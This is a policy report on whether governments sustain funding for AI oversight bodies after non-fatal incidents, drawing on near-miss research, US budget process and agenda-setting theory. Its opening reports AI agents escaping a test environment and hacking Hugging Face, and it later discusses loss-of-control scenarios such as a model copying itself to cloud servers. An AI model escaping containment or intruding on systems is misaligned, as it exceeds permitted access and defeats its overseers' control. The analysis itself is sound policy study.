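# Whether governments sustain investment in AI oversight after non-fatal incidents

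## What counts as a non-fatal incident and as sustained investment

When a technology or a disease causes alarm but few or no deaths, a government can give more money, staff and legal powers to the bodies responsible for preventing the next event. Some governments keep these increases for decades, some let them lapse after a year or two, and some never make any.

In a recent non-fatal incident, in July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped a test environment at the developer OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. They had also breached other services, according to *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face* (Moon, 2026). In November the US government's testing centre for advanced AI still had $10 million a year, according to *Staff at the US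 center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), the same sum that Congress had set before the break-in. But four months is less than half of one American budget cycle, so the unchanged sum could mean either a decision not to act or no decision yet. Distinguishing between the two requires definitions and some knowledge of how budgets work.

### Incidents and near misses

A non-fatal incident is an event in which a technology or disease caused, or could have caused, serious harm but killed nobody, or very few people, in the country whose response is being examined. The term is broader than the official vocabulary for AI, which separates actual harm from potential harm. *Name it to tame it*, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, defines an "AI incident" as an event that leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure,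 a breach of legally protected rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these. Neither definition treats deaths separately. "Non-fatal incident" includes events of both kinds because a government has to decide about funding after either.

A near miss is an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster and did not, partly by luck. The nearest official term is the OECD's "serious AI hazard", which, as quoted by techUK, a British trade association, is something that "could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or AI disaster". The match is loose because the OECD's term does not involve luck and covers circumstances as well as events, so a flaw that sits unnoticed in a program for years can be a hazard. If a power station's main cooling pump fails and the backup starts as designed, the safeguards have worked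 and the event is an incident but not a near miss. It would be a near miss if the backup started only because a technician happened to be servicing it that morning. Classifying an event as a near miss therefore requires judging what would otherwise have happened, and competent investigators may disagree.

The definition says "very few people" rather than "nobody" so that it can include outbreaks of disease. An infection dangerous enough to alarm a health ministry nearly always kills someone, so a rule of zero deaths would exclude almost every health case, including some of the longest budget records. An epidemic may also kill thousands of people in one region but only a handful in the country whose budget is being studied. Such cases still bear on whether a government keeps paying when it has not suffered mass deaths at home. They are less clear examples of a non-fatal incident than a near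 miss at a power station, because voters have seen deaths on the news, and any comparison between the two has to allow for that.

### The parts of oversight capacity

Oversight capacity is the staff, money, equipment, legal powers and access to information with which a government can test, monitor, investigate and respond. Outsiders can count the money, so they tend to use it as a measure of the rest, even where the rest depends on things a budget cannot buy. An AI testing body needs engineers who could earn far more at the companies they examine, and the law may limit how many it can hire. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a bill approved by a US House committee in June 2026 capped the number of "critical technical experts" at the American centre. The body also needs computers large enough to run the models and access to models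 before their release, which requires either the developers' agreement or a law that obliges them to provide it. Someone must also decide beforehand who acts when a test goes badly.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, try to turn such needs into a checklist governments could use to assess themselves. Their method comes from defence planning. Planners collect a wide range of scenarios and ask what a state would have to be able to do in each, rather than ranking dangers by likelihood, which AI experts estimate very differently. If an unreleased model copied itself onto rented cloud computers, for example, someone would have to detect it, an agency would have to be responsible for the problem, and the law would have to permit an order to cut the machines off. Mengesha and colleagues define a capability as a function paired with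 a target, such as containing (the function) a deployed model (the target). They use "capacity" for how much of a capability a given government has.

The team listed 65 capabilities and rated 13 of them against four kinds of scenario: loss of control over an AI system, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attack and AI-assisted cyberattack. For each pairing, the raters asked whether the scenario created a need for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it, and whether anything else could replace it. They then scored its effectiveness and side effects. All but one of the 13 needed preparation in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, with no substitute for any of them. Biological scenarios required few, and existing institutions could do more of the work in those cases.

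The evidence behind these figures is thin. Mengesha and colleagues call the numbers illustrative, they did the rating themselves, and nobody rated a capability more than twice. But the general pattern is plausible, and it suggests that budget can be a misleading measure of capacity. If a response needs twelve things together, a government that cuts one to save a small part of the cost may lose most of its protection.

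The earlier American recommendations in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) overlap with this list. They include regular interviews with developers' employees, auditors stationed inside the companies (modelled on resident inspectors in nuclear safety), an emergency unit, written plans with agreed triggers, drills, and a clearer division of responsibility among agencies. Much of this would cost little compared with a laboratory. But a company could refuse the auditors access unless the law required it, and an agency can quietly drop drills without any change in its budget.

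### How money reaches an American agency

In US law, an authorisation creates or permits a programme and may name a sum, while an appropriation supplies the money. Saturno and Lynch (2023) explain in *The Appropriations Process*, a guide from Congress's research service, that an authorisation by itself provides no money. Under House and Senate rules, the sum it names is a ceiling, and Congress may appropriate less or nothing. Congress can also fund a programme that has no current authorisation, because only the chambers' rules require authorisation first. For example, the AI testing centre received up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 without a statute of its own. The House bill of June 2026 would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 but would not supply the money. Roll Call reported that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that level "insufficient" and proposed an amendment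 for $100 million, then withdrew it.

Most appropriations last for one fiscal year, from 1 October to 30 September, though Congress can make money available for several years or until an agency has spent it. Documents that accompany the law often give the details. One such statement for fiscal 2026, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, gave "no less than $55,000,000" to AI research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the centre's parent agency, and "up to $10,000,000" to the centre. This wording set a minimum for NIST's AI research but only a maximum for the centre, so the centre had no guaranteed amount. Committee reports of this type do not bind an agency unless the act incorporates them, according to Saturno and Lynch, although agencies tend to follow them.

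Congress rarely passes all its regular appropriations bills on time. Saturno and Lynch, in their 2023 guide, count only four years since fiscal 1977 in which it did so, most recently fiscal 1997. In the other years it has relied on continuing resolutions, which fund agencies temporarily, typically at the previous year's rate. Most of these resolutions also forbid agencies to start new programmes, apart from listed exceptions called anomalies. They therefore tend to protect existing funding and delay new spending prompted by an incident. Congress cleared a continuing resolution on 1 September 2026, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in (Smith 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). It runs to 11 December, and another is the most likely next step, according to Trapnell (2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). An unchanged $10 million in the autumn of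 2026 is therefore the default result when Congress makes no exception.

The regular budget would not have been much quicker. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), presented in March, shows the institute spending its 2026 money, waiting on the president and Congress for 2027, and preparing a request for 2028, all at the same time. Unless Congress adds money on its own initiative, an event in July 2026 could probably not affect the regular budget before fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027.

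Congress can fund an agency quickly through an emergency supplemental, which it passes outside the yearly spending bills to meet an urgent and unforeseen need. The agency can usually start spending at once and continue until the money is gone, but Congress has to vote again to replace it. An agency that hires scientists with a supplemental may have to dismiss them two years later if its ordinary budget can't cover their salaries.

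Fee funding comes from the firms that an agency oversees or serves. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), a draft bill for fiscal 2027, would give the International Trade Administration, which promotes American exports, $590 million, including $12 million "to be derived from fees" that the agency keeps. The draft exempts these fees from the general rule that federal agencies hand their receipts to the Treasury. The fees still pass through a yearly bill, so charging industry does not by itself free an agency from Congress.

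In Britain, the Treasury sets departments' spending limits for several years at a time in a spending review, and Parliament's yearly votes normally confirm them. A unit funded in one review is fairly safe until the next. If ministers want to set up a unit after an incident between reviews, they have to fund it from reserves or take money from other programmes.

### Measuring what lasts

Sustained investment means capacity still above its pre-incident level, after inflation, three or more years later. No response to an incident of July 2026 can pass that test before 2029. For older cases a single fraction, the share of the post-incident increase still in place, allows comparison across countries and fields:

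share still in place in year t = (budget in year t − baseline) ÷ (peak − baseline)

The baseline is the budget in the last full year before the incident, and the peak is the highest yearly budget after it. All figures are adjusted to the prices of a single year. A result of 100% means the whole increase remains, zero means the budget is back at the baseline, and a negative result means it is below the baseline. If a government added nothing, the peak equals the baseline and the fraction is undefined, so the entry is "no increase". The dollar amounts belong beside the percentage, since keeping all of a tiny increase may matter less than keeping half of a large one.

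In this hypothetical example, an agency has a budget of $20 million in the year before an incident. Congress triples the budget in real terms, cuts it a year later and then holds it at the same dollar amount, while prices rise each year by 4% of their starting level.

| Year after incident | Budget in cash ($ million) | Price level | Budget in year-0 prices ($ million) | Share still in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
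| 0 (baseline) | 20.0 | 100 | 20.0 | – |
| 1 (peak) | 62.4 | 104 | 60.0 | 100% |
| 2 | 48.0 | 108 | 44.4 | 61% |
| 3 | 48.0 | 112 | 42.9 | 57% |
| 4 | 48.0 | 116 | 41.4 | 53% |
| 5 | 48.0 | 120 | 40.0 | 50% |

In year 3 the calculation is (42.9 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20), or 57%, so this investment counts as sustained. Without the correction for inflation, the share would be 66% in every year from the second onwards, which would hide the gradual loss. Official tables often leave out this correction. For example, a hearing paper from the House Science Committee (2026) lists the White House science office at $8.0 million in 2025, in 2026 and in the request for 2027. It gives the change as zero, although any inflation would make this a cut in real terms.

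A body can keep its budget while losing authority or output, and the fraction would not show that loss. The American testing centre kept its $10 million through 2026, yet by November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, as ABC News reported. Each case therefore also needs a note of the body's remaining powers and its inspections, tests and published findings.

The other weakness is that an increase may already have been coming before the incident. The House committee approved its $20 million authorisation for the testing centre in June 2026, the month before the break-in. If Congress now appropriates that sum for fiscal 2027, a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the doubling to the break-in, even though the proposal came first. If a government had published its plans before the incident, the planned budget for each year is a better baseline than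 the last actual budget. If the invented agency had been due to grow from $20 million to $30 million anyway, the incident would account for $30 million of its $60 million peak, not $40 million. If no plan survives, the best check, though a cruder one, is whether the budget was already rising in the years before the incident.

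## Why a disaster that did not happen can lower concern

People who know that a hazard recently passed without doing harm tend to take fewer precautions against it than people who know nothing of its history. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, joined in later work by Matthew Cronin, found this in experiments on space missions, floods and hurricanes. If legislators respond in the same way, a near miss could reduce support for an oversight body. But none of the experiments involved a legislature, and lower concern after an incident is sometimes justified.

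### Near misses judged as successes

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by chance, depending on the version of the story. Participants rated the lucky manager about the same as the successful one, and rated only the manager of the failed mission significantly differently. Dillon and Tinsley regard this as a lost chance to learn, because nobody holds the lucky manager to account or looks for the flaw as a result.

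A second set of studies tested whether the same leniency affects what people do next. The materials put participants in charge of daily operations and gave them estimates of wheel damage. The supplement by Dillon and Tinsley shows that in one experiment, only the near-miss group, and not the comparison group, received a final paragraph. Participants who knew of the near misses leaned towards the riskier option. They felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley speculate that the feeling comes from association and the estimate from following rules. If so, a committee could feel less urgency about a risk even when its experts' estimate of that risk has not changed.

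In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) studied household decisions. Participants with information about a near miss were less likely to buy flood insurance, whether they were from the general public or had a particular interest in risk and natural disasters. Some chose no insurance at all, according to the press-release service Newswise. In a second study, participants decided whether to evacuate before a hurricane, and the near-miss effect remained strong when the researchers varied the stated probability of damage. The second study is more informative because someone who already knows the odds of damage learns little from an earlier escape.

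### Two readings of one event

A near miss can lower or raise concern, depending on how people interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, distinguish "disasters that did not occur" from "disasters that almost happened". People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later danger and took more risks. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this and encouraged precautions. The pattern appeared in decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling, and among people with different levels of expertise.

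Dillon's *Close encounters* calls people's reading of a near miss "resilient" when they conclude that the system held, and "vulnerable" when they conclude that disaster nearly struck. The same event can support either reading. If a hurricane turns out to sea before it reaches a city, a newspaper could report that the storm changed course and the city suffered no damage, or that it changed course six hours before it would have flooded the hospital. Both reports would be true, but the experiments suggest that readers of the first would prepare less for the next storm.

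The second report contains a fact that the first leaves out, so the effect can't be attributed to phrasing alone. Dillon describes the vulnerable version as adding information about the harm that the event could have caused. The experiments show that people seldom think of this harm themselves when a report omits it. Dillon also thinks that the two versions change people's sense of how serious the consequences could be more than their judgement of how likely the event is.

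The vulnerable reading may have only a modest benefit. In *What Kind of Near-miss Was Ebola* (2014), risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman reviews the research and reports that people with vulnerable near-miss information take about as many precautions as people with no near-miss information. This is compatible with the 2012 result if "more" precautions there means more than after a resilient near miss. An agency that hopes to win funds after a narrow escape might therefore find that even a well-told near miss only cancels the reassurance that the harmless outcome would otherwise give.

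### When an incident should reassure

The same harmless outcome can be evidence that a system is safe or that it is unsafe, depending on what prevented the harm. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much the outcome should raise or lower the estimated risk.

Take the power station from the earlier example, whose backup pump should start when the main one fails. An inspector thinks there is a 20% chance that the backup has a faulty design. A sound backup starts 99 times in 100, and a faulty one starts half the time. If the backup does not start, there is an even chance that something unplanned, such as a technician who happens to be standing beside it, prevents a disaster. Before any incident, the chance that the next failure of the main pump ends in disaster is:

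(0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + (0.8 × 0.01 × 0.5) = 5.4%

Now the main pump fails and nobody comes to harm. If the inspector learns that the backup started by itself, the chance that its design is faulty falls to:

(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.99) = 11%

If the inspector learns instead that the backup stayed off and the technician saved the plant, the chance rises to:

(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 93%

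The even chance of a lucky rescue is the same for both designs, so it cancels out of this last calculation.

| What the inspector knows | Chance that the design is faulty | Chance that the next pump failure ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 5.4% |
| The backup started | 11% | 3.2% |
| The backup did not start, and luck prevented a disaster | 93% | 23% |
| Only that nobody came to harm | 16% | 4.4% |

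The bottom row describes most newspaper readers and probably most legislators. They know that the pump failed and that everyone is safe. That evidence should make them slightly more confident in the plant, because a harmless outcome is more likely if the backup is sound. A fall in concern therefore doesn't prove that they reasoned poorly. The error Dillon and her colleagues identify is feeling reassured even when the account makes clear that chance prevented the harm.

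An observer can't tell the second row from the third without knowing which barrier stopped the harm and whether anyone had planned for it to. The operator usually controls access to the evidence, which is in logs, maintenance records and the memories of the people present. After an AI incident, the developer and its critics may disagree about these facts.

The observer also needs to know how often near misses turn into accidents. Sandman suggests that safety professionals have a rough estimate of this rate, so they take more near misses to mean more accidents to come. Other people have no such estimate, so they treat each harmless near miss as further evidence that the behaviour is safe, which Sandman considers "natural and rational" for someone in that position. He had found no study that tested this explanation.

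Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* describes a month of surveillance data from four airports, in which no two aircraft collided on a taxiway. At Memphis, aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision 5 times in 16,433 interactions, or about 30 per 100,000. At Atlanta, this happened 21 times in 253,360 interactions, or about 8 per 100,000. A high rate could mean that a collision is more likely or that the airport's staff are skilled at handling aircraft close together, and the counts alone cannot show which.

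The pump example also assumes that the inspector knows how often main pumps fail. Nobody knows the failure rate of a new technology, and an incident is evidence about it. Suppose the inspector had expected one failure in twenty years and now expects one in ten. Even if the backup started perfectly, the yearly chance of disaster rises from 0.27% to 0.32%, because the more frequent failures outweigh the inspector's greater confidence in the backup. A regulator could then be right to want more money even if the developer is right that its safeguards worked.

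### Responses to real near misses

Responses to hypothetical storms are a weak guide to responses to real ones, and the field evidence is more mixed. *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) reports a telephone survey of 871 residents of flood-prone parts of Florida, conducted in 2019 while forecasters still thought the hurricane might strike. The hurricane did not make landfall there, and several months later the researchers questioned 255 of the same households again. Average worry about flooding had fallen from 2.6 to 2.4, a small but statistically significant drop (p = 0.017). Residents' other perceptions of flood risk, including its probability, had not changed significantly.

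Residents' worry fell but their estimate of the probability did not, which matches what Dillon and Tinsley found in 2008. But de Wolf and colleagues first surveyed residents during an emergency and had no measurement from before the storm, so residents may simply have returned to their normal level of worry. Their general aversion to risk also fell, from 3.9 to 2.8 on an 11-point scale, which suggests that the emergency had affected more than their views on floods.

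*Risk perceptions and mitigation behaviors of residents following a near-miss wildfire* reports that homeowners near a wildfire that spared them saw less risk afterward but expressed stronger intentions to take nine kinds of precaution. Some people who plan to clear brush never do it, but the result still counts against any theory in which lower perceived risk always means less protection. Dillon also cites a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of South Carolina residents who had left home for Hurricane Bertha, which then struck North Carolina instead. The false alarm had little influence on whether they evacuated for Hurricane Fran later that season. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter* cites some studies in which a close call made farmers more cautious and others in which it made them less so.

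Laboratory studies from outside the original team support the effect. *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events* (Kirshner, 2021) reports four studies, some on rating a project manager and one on natural disasters. Participants prompted to think concretely judged the lucky manager more favourably than those prompted to think abstractly. Kirshner attributes this to base-rate neglect, which means relying on the details of one case and ignoring how often such cases go wrong. The studies compared ways of thinking about a near miss, so they support a mechanism for the effect more than they replicate the 2008 comparison.

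Failed terrorist attacks are closer to the events that prompt governments to act, since the state is responsible for preventing the next one. A field study and two laboratory experiments in *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* show that people's sense of risk declines with time after a failed attack. Their belief that the attack nearly succeeded also weakens, even though the facts of the attack have not changed, and this partly explains why they feel less at risk. Concern about terrorism in general lasted longer than concern about the particular type of attack, and further attempts revived it. In *Individuals' Responses to Near-Miss Events over Time*, a related Georgetown project, Dillon-Merrill, Tinsley and Shiffman found that participants largely discounted the role of luck in preventing casualties.

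### What airlines and NASA learned

Organisations have records, procedures and specialist staff, which might protect them from these errors. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, tested this with data on American airlines from 1990 to 2007. They used fixed-effects Poisson regressions, which suit counts of rare events and in effect compare each airline with itself over time. Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after incidents without clear signs of serious danger.

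Madsen told Georgetown University that airlines learned from a near miss when it belonged to a recognised category that had already caused accidents. The researchers' example of a failure to learn is Southwest Flight 1455, which ran through a metal fence at the end of a short runway in Burbank, California, in March 2000. The pilots had made a steep, fast "slam dunk" approach. Such approaches had worked before, and each earlier landing had made the practice look more acceptable.

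This is the most useful evidence on organisations because it concerns safety records over many years. It is also discouraging for new technologies, because if organisations learn mainly from types of event that have already caused accidents, they will learn least about a hazard that has not yet caused one. Other industries may learn even less than airlines do, since a crash can ruin an airline and few other industries have such good reporting systems.

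A study of NASA, a government agency, examined in-flight anomalies on its unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010, according to the trade magazine Design World. NASA was more likely to recognise near misses as such when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the projects. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* adds that the space shuttle Columbia, lost in 2003, launched when near-miss reporting was low. Leadership may well be the cause, but a recent accident could also have led both leaders to talk about safety and engineers to report more problems. Either way, recognition of near misses varied over time, even within one agency.

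### From individuals to legislatures

None of the experiments by Dillon and her colleagues cover a legislature's decision whether to fund oversight. NASA was judging its own missions, whereas a legislature has to judge someone else's work before making that decision. Dillon calls research on groups "a logical next step" and asks which interpretation would prevail if some members had experienced a resilient near miss and others a vulnerable one. A legislative committee is a group of this kind, and its members also have party loyalties.

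Legislators also have different incentives from participants in the insurance and evacuation studies, who chose protection for themselves and, in the story, would have suffered the damage. Legislators spend public money on a danger that will mostly fall on other people, possibly after they have left office. This could make them less responsive to a near miss than a homeowner, or more willing to pay, since the money is not their own.

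Expert staff are the strongest reason to expect legislatures to do better. They can ask what stopped the harm and find out how often similar safeguards have failed. But expertise alone did not protect the NASA employees in 2008 or the risk specialists in 2011. *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* (Dolan, 2019) reports similar evidence that pilots may judge a past decision by how it turned out. Unlike these groups, Sandman's safety professionals know the accident record of the particular hazard. Committee staff would probably need such a record too, and for a new technology it may not exist.

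Lobbying could raise or lower concern after an incident. A company that opposes new rules has reason to present the incident as proof that its safeguards worked, while an agency that wants a larger budget has reason to call the same incident a lucky escape. Participants in the experiments received one account and no rebuttal. The results therefore suggest that the choice of account matters, but they don't show which account would prevail in a contested hearing.

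The comparison group is the most serious limitation in applying the hurricane studies to budgets. The researchers described a storm to every participant, whether or not the participant had heard of an earlier near miss. Legislators have hundreds of other subjects to deal with, and many would never have considered the hazard without the incident. A near miss might therefore lower their estimate of the danger and still lead to more spending, because it put the subject on their agenda. The experiments also measured one decision, made soon after participants read a story, whereas an oversight body needs its appropriation renewed every year.

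## How attention rises after an incident and why it fades

An incident can put a neglected hazard on a legislature's agenda within days. But money from the regular American budget can take more than a year to follow, and public interest may well have faded by then. Political scientists have studied since the 1970s why attention fades and what a government keeps afterward.

### Policy windows

For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people in Washington who worked on health and transport policy. He concluded that policy depends on three largely separate processes, which he called streams. In the problem stream, statistics, events and complaints persuade people that the government should act on a problem. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, often for years before anyone in power wants one. The politics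 stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. Policy changes most easily in a policy window, a short period when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and willing politicians coincide.

An incident acts mainly on the problem stream. Suppose a research reactor leaks and hurts nobody. A senator who already has a bill for more inspectors can present it as the answer that same week. If no such bill exists, specialists have to start drafting one during the news coverage and may finish long after it ends. The window can also close because politicians feel a hearing has dealt with the matter, or because a sympathetic minister leaves office. Other windows open on a schedule, such as when a law expires or a budget is up for renewal, so advocates who miss the first chance may get another if people still remember the leak.

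### The issue-attention cycle

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described five stages of public interest in a problem. In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition alarms some experts but few other people. A dramatic event then brings "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", when the public is frightened but confident that the country can solve the problem. In the third stage, people realise that a solution would be expensive and would require some of them to give up things they like. Interest then gradually declines as people become discouraged or bored and another issue starts to cause alarm. In the post-problem stage, the issue gets only occasional attention, though programmes started in the second stage may still be running.

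Downs thought a problem was most likely to go through this cycle if it hurt only a minority, if its causes also benefited many people or powerful ones, and if it was not exciting in itself. Most non-fatal incidents fit this description because few people suffer, users like the technology and its makers profit from it, and reporters soon have no new harm to describe. Nisbet (2006) adds that media attention depends on lobbying, journalists' need for a story and competition from other issues.

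Downs relied on his own impressions of environmental politics. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested his idea on 2,071 changes to US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982, including creations, replacements and abolitions. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, and the peaks came at different times. Where the comparison was possible, activity averaged 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. After a burst of new organisations, governments typically replaced them with others that had similar purposes.

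The 66% figure should be treated with some caution because the "1930s" in these data cover less than seven years and the "1970s" more than twelve. Peters and Hogwood list transport among the areas that rose, but their counts average about 2.2 changes a year before its peak in the 1960s and 1.8 a year afterwards. In welfare, which peaked in the same decade, the yearly rate roughly doubled. These are also counts of reorganisations, and an agency can go through several while its budget shrinks.

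Peters and Hogwood also noticed that Downs never made clear whether the public realises the cost before or after the government has acted. The order matters for an oversight body because, if the government acts first, an office with a budget already exists when enthusiasm fades, and its staff and clients have reasons to defend it.

### Focusing events and paper plans

Thomas Birkland, a political scientist at North Carolina State University, studies focusing events, which are sudden, fairly rare events that the public and policymakers learn about at the same time. These events cause harm or show that greater harm is possible, so a near miss can qualify.

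How long attention lasts depends partly on the hazard. In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland counted *New York Times* stories from 1990 to 2002. All but 13 of the 376 hurricane stories concerned an actual storm, whereas 210 of the 345 earthquake stories did not report on a particular earthquake, and many of these discussed larger earthquakes to come. One likely reason is that the United States has had a federal earthquake research programme since 1977, so journalists have scientists to call between disasters.

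Attention does not guarantee that a government learns anything. Writing for The Society Pages, Birkland describes five common responses to a disaster:

- The government changes policy at once and makes little effort to learn from the event, as Congress did with the Patriot Act after September 11.
- Officials produce a superficial report that states the obvious or protects them from blame. His example is the White House report on Hurricane Katrina.
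- An investigation takes place and policy changes, but the changes have little to do with the findings.
- A careful investigation leads to no change because of cost, delay or political opposition.
- A careful investigation leads to changes that follow from it. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, for example, NASA began to inspect heat shields much more closely.

Birkland counts only the last of these as real policy learning. He calls reports from the first three "fantasy learning documents", adapting sociologist Lee Clarke's term for disaster plans written mainly for show. Such reports are likely when officials hurry to "do something" before they have new facts, or when investigators recommend what suits them, as when engineers call for infrastructure spending. A hearing in the week after an incident will probably collect opinions that people already held. Birkland supports his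 categories with examples and judges real learning to be uncommon, but he doesn't count how often each category occurs.

Grant rules can also produce plans that exist only on paper. Under the Stafford Act of 1988, American states could receive money after a disaster for projects to reduce future damage, but only if they had prepared a plan. Research that Birkland cites found that many plans were a formality and that the projects bore little or no resemblance to them. An assessment of oversight capacity that counts emergency plans could therefore overstate that capacity, unless it also checks whether anyone has the staff and authority to carry them out.

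### Why budgets stand still and then jump

A government's budget has far more lines than politicians can review each year, so they carry most over with small adjustments. Warnings about a neglected line can build up for years without effect. When an event draws attention to it, politicians may respond to all the accumulated warnings at once with a large change. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call this pattern of long stability and sudden change "punctuated equilibrium".

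If yearly budget changes came from many small, independent influences, their sizes would roughly follow a bell curve. Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, found that in many Western democracies they follow a power function instead:

chance of a change of at least x = c × x^(−a)

The researchers estimate the constants c and a from the data. Each doubling of x divides the chance by 2^a, so large changes become rare but remain possible in practice. The table below uses invented figures to compare this pattern with a bell curve. Both columns assume that 5% of yearly changes are increases of at least 20%. The bell curve is centred on zero, and a is 2.

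| Increase of at least | Chance under a bell curve | Chance under a power function |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 5% |
| 40% | 0.05% | 1.25% |
| 100% | about 1 in 10,000 trillion | 0.2%, or 1 in 500 |

Jones and colleagues found the same pattern in both presidential and parliamentary systems: most changes are small and a few are huge. In most of these systems, increases were more prone to sudden jumps than decreases were. The exact formula is less certain than the broad pattern. Researchers often identify a power function by plotting the data on logarithmic scales and looking for a straight line, but Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020) warn in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* that this method can mislead.

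After a scare, a small agency's budget in any given year is therefore most likely to be close to the previous year's. Any jump may be out of proportion to the incident, because it also reflects how long politicians had neglected the subject. An increase that is enormous for the agency can still be trivial for the government. Another $50 million would make the American AI testing centre's budget six times as large, yet it is less than a thousandth of 1% of federal spending. Most legislators would not notice an increase that small, and they might not notice if it were later cut.

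An increase in an agency's regular appropriation is more likely to last than an emergency supplemental, because only the regular increase becomes the starting point for the following year's budget, and budget-makers tend to carry figures over. The finding on decreases also suggests that agencies lose money more often through a series of modest cuts than through one large cut, though this is an average and small programmes sometimes disappear in a single year.

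### When regulation follows a crisis

*Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) collects ten case studies of offshore oil, nuclear power and finance from the United States, Europe and Japan. In the concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, the editors reject any general rule that crises produce regulation. They suggest that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have led to no significant regulatory change, while Congress created the Acid Rain Program in 1990 without a prior crisis. The editors focus mainly on how regulation changes after a crisis, since the responses in the book range from cosmetic measures to the reorganisation of whole agencies.

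*Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014), a presentation from the same project, lists conditions that make significant change more likely than cosmetic change. It helps if the government had already invested in reforms that opponents had blocked, if the harm was severe, and if there were clear victims and villains. It also helps if people think the same thing could happen to them, if someone tells a persuasive story about the causes, and if similar crises recur. Severity alone may not be enough. Balleisen lists the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster, which killed 11 people, as a possible case of limited or cosmetic change.

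Non-fatal incidents draw less attention on severity alone, but other factors can compensate. Wiener (2014), in *Recalibrating Risk*, notes that an event may seem more scandalous in a safer society, because people judge it against the risk they are used to. Having someone to blame may also partly make up for the lack of victims. Many corporate scandals involve no deaths, yet in the Niskanen Center's *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy*, a researcher who has studied nearly 70,000 survey respondents with colleagues argues that such scandals can mobilise the public and open a window for regulation.

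Balleisen also points out that regulatory change often takes a decade or more, because investigators have to establish causes and officials have to write and apply the rules. A budget can therefore rise and fall before the main reform takes effect, and a test after three years may miss an unfinished reform. To speed up learning, *Policy Shock* proposes permanent expert agencies that investigate crises and recommend policy, and Balleisen names the US National Transportation Safety Board and the Dutch Safety Board as models. Such an agency already has staff and procedures when an incident occurs, so it can begin while evidence is fresh and continue after news coverage ends.

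### Conditions for lasting reform

Much of this research identifies the same conditions for change after an incident, including a proposal that already exists. In Kingdon's model, such proposals come from the policy stream. Balleisen's list includes blocked reforms, and Birkland names "the preexistence of policy ideas" among the conditions for change after a disaster. By this standard, a proposal for the American AI testing centre was ready in July 2026, because a House committee had approved the bill to authorise the centre the month before.

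Lasting reform also needs an organisation with a stake in the programme and a coalition that keeps supporting it after news coverage fades. Project Impact, which the American disaster agency FEMA started in 1997 to help communities reduce damage from future disasters, was weak on both. When an earthquake struck near Olympia, Washington, in 2001, Seattle suffered relatively little damage, and supporters credited the programme. The Bush administration still ended it that year, calling it ineffective, and members of Congress failed to restore its $25 million. Birkland thinks it was easy to end partly because a previous FEMA director, James Lee Witt, had started it without a mandate from Congress, and partly because few local supporters fought for it.

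Chatham House, a British policy institute, recently restated the conditions in a study of how crises might advance AI governance. It names four factors: how people frame the incident, whether someone has legitimate authority to act, whether there are established ways to turn decisions into action, and whether the main actors' incentives align. The last factor covers the coalition, including advocates who make a reform hard for opponents to reverse. Chatham House also observes that crises speed up existing mechanisms but rarely create new ones. The study is mainly about international governance, but its example of the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack suggests that a limited incident can change institutions within one country.

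After an incident, a government may adopt a proposal that was ready beforehand but has little to do with what happened. Birkland notes that Vice President Dick Cheney and his allies used the September 11 attacks to press for an invasion of Iraq, which had no part in them. A lasting programme can therefore be the wrong one, and a budget that stays high does not prove that a government understood what went wrong.

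### Explanation and prediction

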